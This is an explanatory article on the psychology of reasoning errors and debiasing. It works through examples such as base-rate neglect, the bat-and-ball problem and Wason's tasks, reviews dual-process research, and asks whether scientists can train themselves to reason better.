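# The cognitive science of rational thinking, and whether scientists can train themselves to reason better

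## What rational thinking means and how errors in it are measured

In cognitive science, rational thinking means thinking that meets a stated standard of good reasoning. Psychologists study it by giving people problems about evidence, probability or choice, checking the answers against the rules of logic or mathematics, and looking for patterns in the mistakes. Since about 1960 they have found many such patterns, both in students and in researchers with years of statistical training. They have also tried to teach people to avoid these mistakes. Scientists' work depends on drawing conclusions from evidence, so a mistake that most people make is likely to reach the journals unless something prevents it. Training might do so, as might the way laboratories and journals organise research.

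### Belief, action and standards

Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, call an action instrumentally rational if it is the best means to the person's goals, and a belief epistemically rational if it corresponds to reality. Experimenters usually score how well a belief fits the evidence rather than whether it is true, because a careful reasoner with misleading data may be wrong. Someone with rational beliefs can still act irrationally. For example, a chemist may know that a reaction has a 1 in 50 chance of working but spend a third year on it anyway to avoid wasting the first two.

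To call an answer biased, researchers have to say what the right answer would have been. In *Human Rationality in Research* (2026), the psychologist Ulrike Hahn calls the main standards "yardsticks" and traces logic to antiquity, and probability theory and decision theory to the 17th century. Hahn points out in a longer review, *Human Rationality* (2026), that even research that aims only to describe behaviour needs such a standard.

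Logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises. Probability theory governs how strongly to believe something and how much to change that belief when new evidence comes in. Under decision theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with two bets. The first offers an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, for an average gain of €5. The second has the same stakes but a two-in-three chance of losing, so its average gain is zero. Someone who cares only about money should prefer the first bet.

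The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative theory, which sets the standard for good reasoning, from a descriptive theory of what people do and a prescriptive theory of what they ought to do given their actual abilities. In its arithmetic example, Peano's axioms define correct addition for everybody but are no use as a lesson plan, and a good lesson for children differs from a good one for adults. A course in reasoning can therefore fail even if every rule in it is correct.

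The standards also cover only part of reasoning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, formal models of rationality apply only to narrow, well-defined domains, and researchers have mostly been unable to formalize reasoning by analogy or from background knowledge. Much of science depends on reasoning of this kind. For example, no theorem determines which odd result a biologist should spend a year studying, so an experimenter can't mark the choice as an error. Psychologists have measured the part of reasoning that has right answers, and even there some of them, including Gigerenzer (2024) in *The rationality wars*, dispute that logic and probability theory supply a universal norm.

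### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If someone chosen at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

A person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease, although 95% is a tempting answer. If 100,000 people take the test, about 100 of them will have the disease, and all 100 will test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 5%, or 4,995, will also test positive. So only 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive will have the disease.

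Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in general form. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence E. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Here H is "this person has the disease" and E is "the test is positive", so the rule gives (1 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), which is 0.0196.

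The test is still informative, because a positive result raises the chance of disease about twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 2%. The 95% figure is how often healthy people test negative. Anyone who answers 95% has ignored how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. The base rate can matter more than the test. If the person had symptoms that point to the disease in 1 case out of 10, the same positive result would mean about a 69% chance of disease.

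People make this mistake in experiments. Kahneman and Tversky gave several hundred people a problem about a cab involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Blue, and people must estimate the probability that it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the most common answer and the median answer were both 80%, which is the witness's reliability, while Bayes' rule gives 41%.

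Researchers face a version of the disease problem whenever they read a statistically significant result. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 hypotheses are true, that studies detect 80 of the true ones, and that 5% of the 900 false ones also reach significance. That makes 80 correct findings and 45 mistaken ones, so more than a third of the significant results are wrong. A researcher who reads "significant at 5%" as "95% likely to be true" has neglected the base rate of true hypotheses.

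### Heuristics and biases

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave this kind of error its best-known explanation in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people assess probabilities with a few heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. They compared this to the way we judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. That generally works, but in fog it leads us to think that things are further away than they are.

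A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency of judgement to depart from a stated standard. Averaging over more people or more attempts does not remove it. The neurobiologist Richard Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, illustrates bias with a game of darts. One player scatters darts all over the board, and another lands every dart in a tight cluster well to the left of the bullseye. Only the second player's throws show bias, because they all miss in the same direction.

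One of the shortcuts is representativeness, or judging probability by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times as high in the first case, but the two sets of participants gave nearly the same answers. One sketch, of a married man called Dick who was able, motivated and popular with colleagues, gave no clue to his profession, and people put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% whichever group they had been told about. With no sketch to read, they correctly said 70% or 30%. They knew how to use a base rate but stopped using it once they had a description, which suggests that explaining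 the rule may not be enough to correct the error.

Another of their problems concerns a town with two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger one and about 15 in the smaller. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies born were boys. Which hospital records more such days, or do both record about the same number?

Ninety-five undergraduates were asked which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. Of these students, 53 said about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 the smaller. The smaller is right, because small samples tend to stray further from the average. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital would average about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25. Scientists make the same mistake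 when they trust a striking effect in a small sample as much as the same effect in a large one.

Resemblance also produces the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. *Adieu Bias*, a French study (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), used sketches such as this one: Kadin is 32, has studied astronomy and likes science fiction. Is Kadin more likely to be a longshoreman, or a longshoreman and a stargazer? The second option fits the sketch better, but it cannot be more probable, because every longshoreman who watches the stars is also a longshoreman.

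Two more shortcuts appear in the 1974 article. Availability is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly think that more English words begin with r than have r as their third letter, because it is easier to search for words by their first letter. Anchoring is making an estimate that stays too close to a starting number. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, so carelessness is a poor explanation for it.

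### Wason's tasks

The English psychologist Peter Wason studied a failing closer to laboratory work, in how people test hypotheses. For *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), he told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down further sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident.

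Most people form a guess such as "numbers going up by two", try sets like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" each time and announce their guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at the first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. The six successful students tried 8 sets on average before announcing a rule, and the others fewer than 4. The successful students also tried far more sets that broke their own current guess. A set like 1, 2, 10 shows that "going up by two" is wrong, because it gets a "yes" without fitting that guess. In more than half of the cases where students were told their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule.

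Wason's experiment is the classic demonstration of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes, though it covers only the seeking. Wason also chose a rule that would almost certainly mislead students who tested only confirming examples. If the rule had been narrower than their guesses, examples that fitted a guess would soon have received a "no". Looking for confirming cases therefore works well in some investigations and badly in others, and researchers seldom know beforehand which kind they are doing.

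Wason's other well-known puzzle, from 1968, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, say, D, K, 3 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other" holds for all four?

The answer is D and 7, since only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. Turning over the 3 is useless, because the rule allows any letter there. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and looked at the four most commonly reported choices. In abstract versions like this one, 19% of those choices were correct, and 39% were the cards that the rule mentions, D and 3. When the rule was like "a person drinking beer must be over 19" and participants had to pick out possible offenders, 64% were correct. When the rule was about an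 everyday subject without offenders, such as destinations and means of transport, only 29% were correct. Familiarity seems to explain a small part of the difference at best, and looking for rule-breakers seems to explain more. People who can take a logical step in one setting may well miss it in another.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often explain such results with a dual-process theory, in which fast intuition and slow deliberation together produce our answers. If a banana and an apple cost $1.40 together, and the banana costs $1.00 more than the apple, the price that comes to mind at once for the apple is 40 cents. But then the banana alone would cost $1.40, so the correct answer is 20 cents. In the traditional version of the theory, as Franiatte and colleagues describe it, an intuitive "System 1" produces the 40 cents and a deliberate "System 2" may or may not correct it.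 Deliberation takes effort, so people often keep their first answer. It also requires knowledge, such as the rules of probability. In his fuller model of the mind, Stanovich calls such learned rules and concepts mindware. Psychologists disagree about how much of the correction comes from deliberation.

### How to tell whether training works

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a cognitive bias, whether by training the person or by changing the task. It can easily seem to have worked when it hasn't. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But exceptionally good and bad landings are partly due to luck, so the next attempt will usually be nearer the average whatever the instructor says.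 Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. For the same reason, if a course enrols people because they scored badly on a reasoning test, their scores will tend to rise afterwards even if the course taught them nothing.

The remedy is a comparison group and random assignment, in which a coin toss or its equivalent decides who gets the training. Born describes a scientist who puts the first ten mice out of the cage into the drug group. The easiest mice to catch may be the sick ones or the least fearful, which would ruin a trial of an anxiety drug. Volunteers for a reasoning course probably also differ from other people in interest and ability before the course starts. Franiatte and colleagues randomly assigned 70 of their 147 participants to a training group, which received short explanations of the correct answers. The other 77 solved the same problems without explanations. Both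 groups had the same practice and familiarity with the test, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the explanations.

Studies use different tests with different numbers of questions, so researchers report the size of an effect in a common unit, the standardised effect size d:

d = (average of the trained group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

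The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If the trained group averages 6 right answers out of 10, the control group averages 5, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 69% of the control group. That percentage would be about 58% for a d of 0.2 and 79% for a d of 0.8. The variant g has the same interpretation but adjusts d slightly downward for small samples, by about 2% when each group has 20 people.

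A modest gain can look large in this unit when the students are very similar. If the standard deviation in that example were 1 instead of 2, the same gain of one question would give a d of 1.0. A test that closely resembles the lessons can also make a modest gain look large.

Transfer means applying what people learned to problems or settings unlike those in the training. Someone who has just learned to solve the disease problem will probably manage another disease with different numbers. Scientists would need to recognize the same structure in a stack of significant results when no one has told them it is a probability problem, which is much harder. They would also need retention, which means that the effect of training lasts. Only a later test can measure this, because a quiz ten minutes after the lesson shows only that people understood it.

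### Three questions about scientists

Whether scientists can train themselves to reason better depends first on whether they share these errors. Tversky and Kahneman thought they do, at least when they think intuitively. By their account, people with statistical training avoid simple mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of red, but make similar mistakes when a problem's structure is less obvious. They cited a study in which experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and chose samples that were too small in their own work. Experiments on scientists provide direct evidence on this question, as do observations of working laboratories, where researchers have colleagues, instruments and weeks of time that a participant with a questionnaire lacks.

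Some studies test whether training reduces these errors by comparing students before and after courses that last years. But students choose their own courses and change for other reasons while they take them. Randomised trials can separate the effect of training from these influences, but most are short, and they often test people on problems much like those they practised.

Whether any improvement in reasoning carries over to research itself is the hardest thing to measure, because an open scientific problem has no known answer to check against. Studies of trained professionals making real decisions come closest. Tests of research procedures provide an alternative to compare with training. Blinding, for example, keeps the people who record or analyse the data from knowing which samples received which treatment. It can protect a result even when the researcher's own judgement is still biased.

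## Laboratory experiments on intuition and deliberation

If people reason badly because they act on the first answer that comes to mind, a course in reasoning should mostly teach them to stop and check, but if good reasoners usually have the right answer from the start, it should instead drill the rules until they come to mind unprompted. Psychologists can now separate a person's first answer from the considered one. Their results cast doubt on the older view that good reasoning consists largely of catching one's own mistakes, though newer experiments also cast some doubt on the view that replaced it, that good reasoners usually start with the right answer.

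### The corrective account

Kahneman, Stanovich and the British psychologist Jonathan Evans are the best-known defenders of the older view, traditional dual-process theory. They hold that only people with enough ability and motivation work a problem through and overrule a wrong first answer.

The standard illustration is the bat-and-ball problem, which Shane Frederick published in 2005 as part of his Cognitive Reflection Test. It is the original of the banana-and-apple puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. Write b for the price of the ball, so that the bat costs b + 1.00. Then

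b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

2b = 0.10

b = 0.05

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. People who answer 10 cents subtract $1.00 from $1.10, which would be right if the bat cost $1.00 rather than $1.00 more than the ball. Most adults who get the problem wrong could do the algebra. On the corrective account, they never start it because they already have an answer.

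These psychologists think intuition can mislead people when a tempting answer conflicts with a rule of logic or mathematics. They don't think it always fails, since any educated adult knows at once what 2 + 2 is. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives an example with two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large one holds 100, 9 of them red. You choose a tray and win a prize if you draw a red marble from it. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives a 9% chance of winning and the small one gives 10%.

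Early evidence fitted the account well. People who solved such problems took longer than people who didn't, and scored higher on ability tests. Hurrying people, or making them memorise something at the same time, lowered their accuracy. But the drop was often small. In one of the largest experiments, cited by De Neys, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) restricted deliberation on a wide range of classic problems, and accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. If correct answers depended on deliberation, accuracy should have fallen much further.

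### The two-response method

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a method that takes two answers per problem. A single correct answer can't show whether the person had to correct a mistake first. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) used this method with trick questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. In the first experiment, 100 Americans answered 20 multiple-choice questions online. Half contained an impostor like Moses, and half were ordinary versions without one.

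1. The participant looks for two seconds at a 3 × 3 grid with four crosses in it and tries to remember where they are.
2. The question appears, with "This question can't be answered in this form" among the four options. The participant has five seconds to pick the first answer that comes to mind, still holding the grid in memory.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
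4. The participant picks out the remembered pattern from four grids.
5. The same question appears again, now with no time limit and nothing to memorise. The participant gives a final answer and a second confidence rating.

The deadline and the memory task are meant to leave too little time and attention for deliberation. To set the deadline, the experimenters gave the questions to 50 other people without restrictions. These people took 7.2 seconds on average to answer a trick question correctly, and only a quarter of these correct answers came within five seconds. The experimenters threw out the 18% of trials in which the participant missed the deadline or picked the wrong grid, because the participant might have been deliberating.

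On 63% of trials with a trick question, participants' first and final answers were both wrong, and on 19% both were right. On 17% they began wrong and corrected themselves, and on about 1% they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. For the average participant who got any of these questions right in the end, 46% of the right final answers had been right from the start, whereas the corrective account predicts that almost none would be.

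Lucky guessing explains little of this. People got 89% of the ordinary questions right under the same conditions, and 86% of their wrong answers to trick questions were the tempting one, which random clicking would not produce. Some participants may have managed a little deliberation in five seconds, which is harder to rule out, so Beucler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a four-second deadline and a harder pattern of five dots in a 4 × 4 grid. The share of correct final answers that had also been correct at first fell to 28%.

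The stricter limits in the second experiment changed the results, although De Neys had written two years earlier that such limits typically don't, and had taken this as a sign that the usual limits already keep deliberation to a minimum. Accuracy on the ordinary questions hardly moved (86%), so people could still follow what they were reading. Some of the "intuitive" answers in the first experiment were therefore probably quick deliberation. In the second experiment, reconsidering their answers raised people's accuracy on the trick questions from 13% to 34%, and more of the correct final answers came from correcting a wrong first answer than from being right the first time.

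The share differs between kinds of problem. De Neys's review concludes that people who solve logic and probability puzzles such as the bat and ball usually had the right answer at the first attempt. Beucler and De Neys (2026) used the method on word puzzles in which people must find one word that goes with three others, such as "bank" for river, note and account. Hendrick's *Rethinking Fast and Slow* reports that about 70% of the correct final answers were already correct at the first attempt, which had a deadline of six to eight seconds. These puzzles aren't designed to suggest a wrong answer, so they measure how people find an idea rather than how they avoid an error. People whose knowledge was more interconnected, as measured by a word-listing task, did better at the first attempt. People were more likely to need the extra time when the solution was more distant in meaning from the three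 words.

### Doubts about wrong answers

People who answer incorrectly may still sense that something is wrong. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, tested this with base-rate problems. In one, a psychologist has written descriptions of 995 women and 5 men and picks one at random. It describes Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes loud music and beer. Participants judge whether Jo is more likely to be a man or a woman. The description suggests a man, but the base rate favours a woman. In the control version, the numbers of men and women are switched, so the description and the base rate both point to a man.

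People who answered "man" were clearly less confident in the version where the numbers contradicted that answer than in the other version, which suggests that they had taken some notice of the 995 women. Another group of students showed the same drop in confidence on conjunction problems, although 13-year-olds did not yet show it. In an earlier study, people who thought aloud while choosing the stereotype hardly ever mentioned the group sizes. Taken together, these results suggest that people noticed a conflict they could not put into words.

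Whether "woman" is the right answer here depends on the description as well as the numbers. If the description had said that the person had given birth to two children, the answer would be a woman whatever the numbers were. The experimenters therefore chose descriptions that pointed only moderately towards one group.

In the Moses experiments, people had similar doubts even when they answered in a hurry. Their average confidence was 72% for wrong answers to trick questions and 90% for right answers to ordinary ones. They were also less confident in first answers that they went on to change. These doubts could make training easier, because a course could teach people to act on them. But 72% is still fairly high, and in the first experiment people doubted their errors least on the questions that the most people got wrong, though this pattern was not statistically significant in the second experiment.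 Scientists who double-check only what feels wrong will therefore tend to miss the most convincing mistakes.

### Who has good intuitions

Cognitive capacity, roughly what ability tests measure, predicts success on these problems. On the corrective account this is because able people are better at overruling a bad first answer. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, used the two-response method to check. Over two studies, capacity correlated at r = 0.44 with being right at the first answer and at r = 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common: 19% for right first answers and 5% for corrections. (Another version of the abstract gives 0.42 and 0.13, which makes the contrast sharper.)

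In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in while ignoring the word's meaning. Their participants judged a problem on one aspect, such as whether the conclusion was believable, while ignoring another, such as whether it followed logically. People with high cognitive capacity had trouble ignoring the logic or the statistics even when told to, which suggests that these came to mind on their own.

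A correlation can't show where good intuitions come from. De Neys thinks that people mostly learn them. For example, a child works out 3 × 10 by adding 10 three times, while an adult knows that it is 30. Children also spend years at school practising the rule for comparing ratios, which solves the marble problem. De Neys concedes that there is little direct evidence for this explanation so far, but one study of middle and high school students fits it. *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the students relied on slow thinking to solve logical puzzles before their correct intuitions had fully matured. It is an open question how much of a researcher's training becomes automatic in this way. *From Knowledge to Intuition* (Schoenmakers and De Neys, 2026) describes a project that uses the two-response method with counterintuitive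 scientific statements to find out when scientific concepts become intuitive.

### De Neys's critique

De Neys uses these results to argue against two assumptions of the corrective account. One, which he calls exclusivity, is that only deliberation can produce the correct answer to a problem like the bat and ball. The two-response experiments count against it, though he accepts that no experiment could refute it outright. The corrective account doesn't say how many seconds of thought amount to deliberation, so a defender can always reply that the deadline left enough time to deliberate.

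He also criticizes theories of what makes a person switch from intuition to deliberation. A common explanation is that deliberation monitors intuition and takes over when the two disagree. But if only deliberation can produce the correct answer, you would have to deliberate before you could notice a disagreement, and by then you have already switched. Some theorists propose that a low-effort form of deliberation does the monitoring. But if low effort is enough to find the correct answer, full-effort deliberation is unnecessary, and if it isn't enough, the monitor has nothing to compare the intuition with. Others propose that both processes run all the time, which would waste effort on every easy question and delay intuitive answers until deliberation finished.

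De Neys's solution is to let intuition produce both answers. In his model "10 cents" and "5 cents" each come to mind with some strength between 0 and 1, and a person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths. When U rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate, and when it falls below the threshold again, they stop.

In a hypothetical example of learning under this model, the threshold is 0.5. A beginner's intuition has a strength of 0.9 for "10 cents" and 0.2 for "5 cents", so U is 0.3 and the beginner answers "10 cents" with only slight doubt. After some practice, "5 cents" reaches 0.6, which raises U to 0.7, and the person stops to think. After much more practice, "5 cents" reaches 0.9 and "10 cents" fades to 0.3, so U falls to 0.4 and the person gives the right answer immediately. On this model, people become slower and less sure of themselves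 when they have half-learned a rule, then fast once they have fully learned it. Someone testing students halfway through a course could easily mistake the early slowness and doubt for failure.

Deliberation in this model doesn't always help. People can use the extra time to look for arguments for their first answer, and a scientist with a favourite hypothesis and a good knowledge of the literature will usually find some. But deliberation can also help people justify a correct hunch, which scientists have to do to convince referees. In experiments by Bago and De Neys, people who gave the right answer at once often couldn't explain it until they had thought it over.

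De Neys's model is still preliminary. In it, two very weak intuitions of equal strength (0.1 each) produce as much uncertainty as two very strong ones (0.9 each), which he calls a likely oversimplification.

### Doing without the two systems

Some psychologists go further and would abandon dual-process theories altogether. They accept De Neys's criticisms and conclude that the puzzle about switching between systems exists only because theorists divided thinking into two. The division assumes that speed, lack of effort and lack of intention go together, but people often do things quickly and on purpose, or spontaneously but with effort. These critics argue that nobody has shown that the features correlate well enough to count as one thing. They would rather ask how much time and effort a given problem takes, and how people learn to judge that. On one proposal, people learn by trial and error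 which kinds of problem benefit from extra effort, without needing a second system.

De Neys considers most of this irrelevant, because his arguments apply whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. The two-response results do not depend on the existence of two systems either. They show what people answer in five seconds with their memory occupied and what they answer when they have as much time as they want.

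### Logic or matching words

A correct first answer doesn't prove that the person has grasped the rule. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, examined one of the main findings cited as evidence for "logical intuitions". When people judge only whether a conclusion is believable, they are more likely to accept it if it also follows logically from the premises, which suggests that they notice the logic without trying to. But the conclusions of valid arguments also tend to repeat words from the premises, and people may be responding to that repetition instead.

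To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenters used arguments like these, which all begin "If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little."

| Second premise and conclusion | Follows logically? | Matches the first premise? |
|---|---|---|
| John is hungry, so he has eaten too little | Yes | Yes |
| John is hungry, so he has eaten too much | No | No |
| John has eaten too little, so he is hungry | No | Yes |
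| John has eaten too little, so he is full | No | No |

The third argument is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. John may have eaten too little and still not be hungry, for example because he is ill. Scientists commit this fallacy when they argue that their theory is true because an effect it predicts occurred. The effect may well support the theory, but other theories could predict it too.

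In the first experiment, 202 students judged some arguments for logic and others for believability, before and after a lesson in logic. Before the lesson, when judging believability, they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 48 percentage points. But among the invalid arguments, they also accepted matching ones more often than non-matching ones, by 46 points, and differences in validity can't explain this second gap.

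For the second experiment, Ghasemi and colleagues gave 130 other students a simpler and stricter lesson. Students who scored below 90% on a test at the end had to repeat the lesson, up to three times in all. Their preference for matching fallacies fell from 93 points before the lesson to 21 after it when they judged logic, but did not reliably change when they judged believability, where they kept responding to the matching words.

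This is strong evidence against one argument for logical intuitions, but it doesn't refute all of them. When students judged believability, they were told to set logic aside, so those who ignored the lesson were following instructions. The lesson was also short, and in De Neys's theory a rule becomes automatic only after a lot of practice. Matching words also can't explain why people solve the bat-and-ball problem quickly. Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that people may use other shortcuts in such cases. In the problem about Jo, for instance, a person who just picks the larger group will be marked right without knowing anything about Bayes' rule.

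### What a course should teach

These theories imply different ways to teach reasoning. On the corrective account, a course should teach the rules and the habit of checking, and its graduates should do better when they have time to think but not when rushed. De Neys would rather use practice to strengthen correct intuitions, which on his model should improve rushed first answers. Some evidence supports this. Short explanations of the correct solution have raised the accuracy of first answers as well as final ones. Ghasemi and colleagues think such brief lessons mostly remind people of rules they already know, so they may be less helpful to someone who never learned the rule.

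If matching is the better explanation, people may solve a problem at once because it looks like the ones in the lesson, then get the next one wrong because it looks different. Testing this would require a course that includes problems where the surface clue and the rule lead to opposite answers, like the third argument in the table. The critics who reject the two systems suggest, more modestly, that people need feedback on which kinds of problem they tend to get wrong, so that they learn where extra effort helps.

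A researcher can spend a week checking whether a theory is true. But researchers also make hundreds of small judgements a week about which result looks odd or which control to run, and they can't stop to examine each one. Better first answers would be most useful for these small judgements. The believability experiments suggest a limit to this, since a scientist who is thinking about whether a result is plausible may not apply a rule of logic they know well unless something prompts them to.

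### Is the problem in the question?

Gigerenzer and others have a more basic objection to this research. They think many supposed biases come from the way experimenters write their problems, or from mental shortcuts that work well in ordinary life but badly in a puzzle designed to make them fail. Gigerenzer calls a shortcut ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, even if it breaks a rule of logic or probability.

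In a well-known experiment, Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About six in ten American students correctly chose San Diego. All the German students did, although they knew much less about either city. Many of them had heard only of San Diego, and because large cities are in the news more often than small ones, choosing the name you recognise usually gives the right answer. How well this shortcut works depends on how closely recognition matches population, however. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego, so students using the same shortcut today would get the answer wrong.

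Base-rate neglect is the most important case for science. Gigerenzer's argument is that people learned about risk by counting cases, long before anyone invented percentages, and that they reason better when a problem comes as counts. He calls these natural frequencies. The disease problem, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% false-positive rate, then becomes:

*Out of every 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 who don't have it, about 50 also test positive. How many of the people who test positive have the disease?*

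The answer is 1 out of 51, or about 2%, the same as before, but counts make the arithmetic much easier. With percentages, you have to multiply each rate by a base rate and then divide by a sum. The counts already include the base rate, because the 1 and the 50 come from the same 1,000 people, so you only have to divide 1 by 51. Counts don't help if each comes from a different total, because a count like "50 out of every 1,000 healthy people" is just another way of writing 5%.

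In *Are Humans Good Intuitive Statisticians After All?* (1996), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave Stanford students both versions of this disease problem. Only 12% solved the version with percentages, while 76% solved the version with counts. The version with counts also spelled out details that the original left unstated, so the format doesn't explain the whole gain. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower success rates in a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, estimating that 4% of people solve such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

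Kahneman and Tversky answered the general objection in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They pointed out that they had reported in 1983 that using counts reduces the conjunction fallacy, and that biases also occur when people estimate frequencies. In one of their experiments, people guessed how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and the average guess was about 13. Others guessed how many would have n as the sixth letter, and the average was about 5. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has n as its sixth letter, so the second count can't be smaller. The hospital problem was also about a frequency, the number of days, and most students got it wrong.

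In *Base-rate Respect* (2007), Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman offered another explanation. They argued that counts help because they let people see how the groups fit inside one another, with the sick people as a small part of everyone who tests positive. A diagram can have a similar effect, and so can percentages if the wording makes the groups clear. On their view, people have trouble with the structure of the problem, and a good format helps by displaying it, not by drawing on a special talent for counts.

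This reply seems right. People's earlier answers were still wrong even if a different format helps more of them find the correct one, and scientific papers will go on reporting percentages and p-values. But Gigerenzer's side has the more useful result, because researchers can quickly rewrite a problem for themselves. Someone looking at a list of significant results can do the count from the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses for their own lab. The hard part is knowing how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with, and changing the format doesn't help with that.

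## Tests of whether rational thinking is separate from intelligence

People with high cognitive capacity tend to get reasoning problems right, often immediately, so these problems may just be another kind of intelligence test. If so, a course in reasoning is less likely to help, because it would have to raise students' general ability. But if good reasoning also depends on rules and habits that people can learn, a course could teach them.

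Stanovich believes that rational thinking is separate from intelligence. *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (Stanovich, 2018) borrows a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes up able to hold one more item in working memory. Stanovich and Baron expect little would change. People would go on using the same ineffective medical treatments and misjudging the same risks, only faster. Their prediction is an intuition rather than evidence, and a critic could reply that some people would use the extra memory to work out that their treatments were ineffective.

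### Three minds

Stanovich divides the mind into three parts by splitting the slow half of dual-process theory in two. The autonomous mind is everything that runs by itself when triggered, including emotional reactions and rules that a person has practised until they are automatic. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one long enough to reason about it. Stanovich calls this cognitive decoupling, and he suspects that tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) mainly measure it. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, standards of belief and habits of thought, such as collecting information before deciding. It determines whether someone stops to think.

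People taking an intelligence test get clearly stated problems and are told to do their best. Many reasoning problems include a tempting wrong answer that people aren't warned about, so scores depend more on people's habits. Two equally able researchers could therefore get different scores because only one habitually checks their answers.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Stanovich attributes errors to failing to engage, missing mindware or harmful mindware. For example, a medical researcher might answer 95% to the rare-disease problem, when the right answer is about 2%.

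The autonomous mind produces the answer of 95% because the 5% false-positive rate is the most noticeable number in the problem. If she accepts that answer without further thought, she has behaved as a "cognitive miser". If she does think further, she also needs to know that the base rate matters. Without that piece of mindware, more thought will only help her justify 95%. She might know the rule but lose track of the healthy people halfway through the calculation. This is a failure of the algorithmic mind, and the error that an intelligence test should predict best. Or she might believe that laboratory tests are practically never wrong, a harmful belief of the kind Stanovich calls contaminated mindware.

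Each cause needs a different remedy: a reminder to check, a lesson in probability, a pencil and paper, or evidence about how often tests fail. Her answer alone doesn't show which cause led to it. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, attribute errors on the disease problem mainly to a gap in knowledge, and errors on the bat-and-ball problem to a failure to think it through. They note that many students answered 10 cents even at MIT, Princeton and Harvard.

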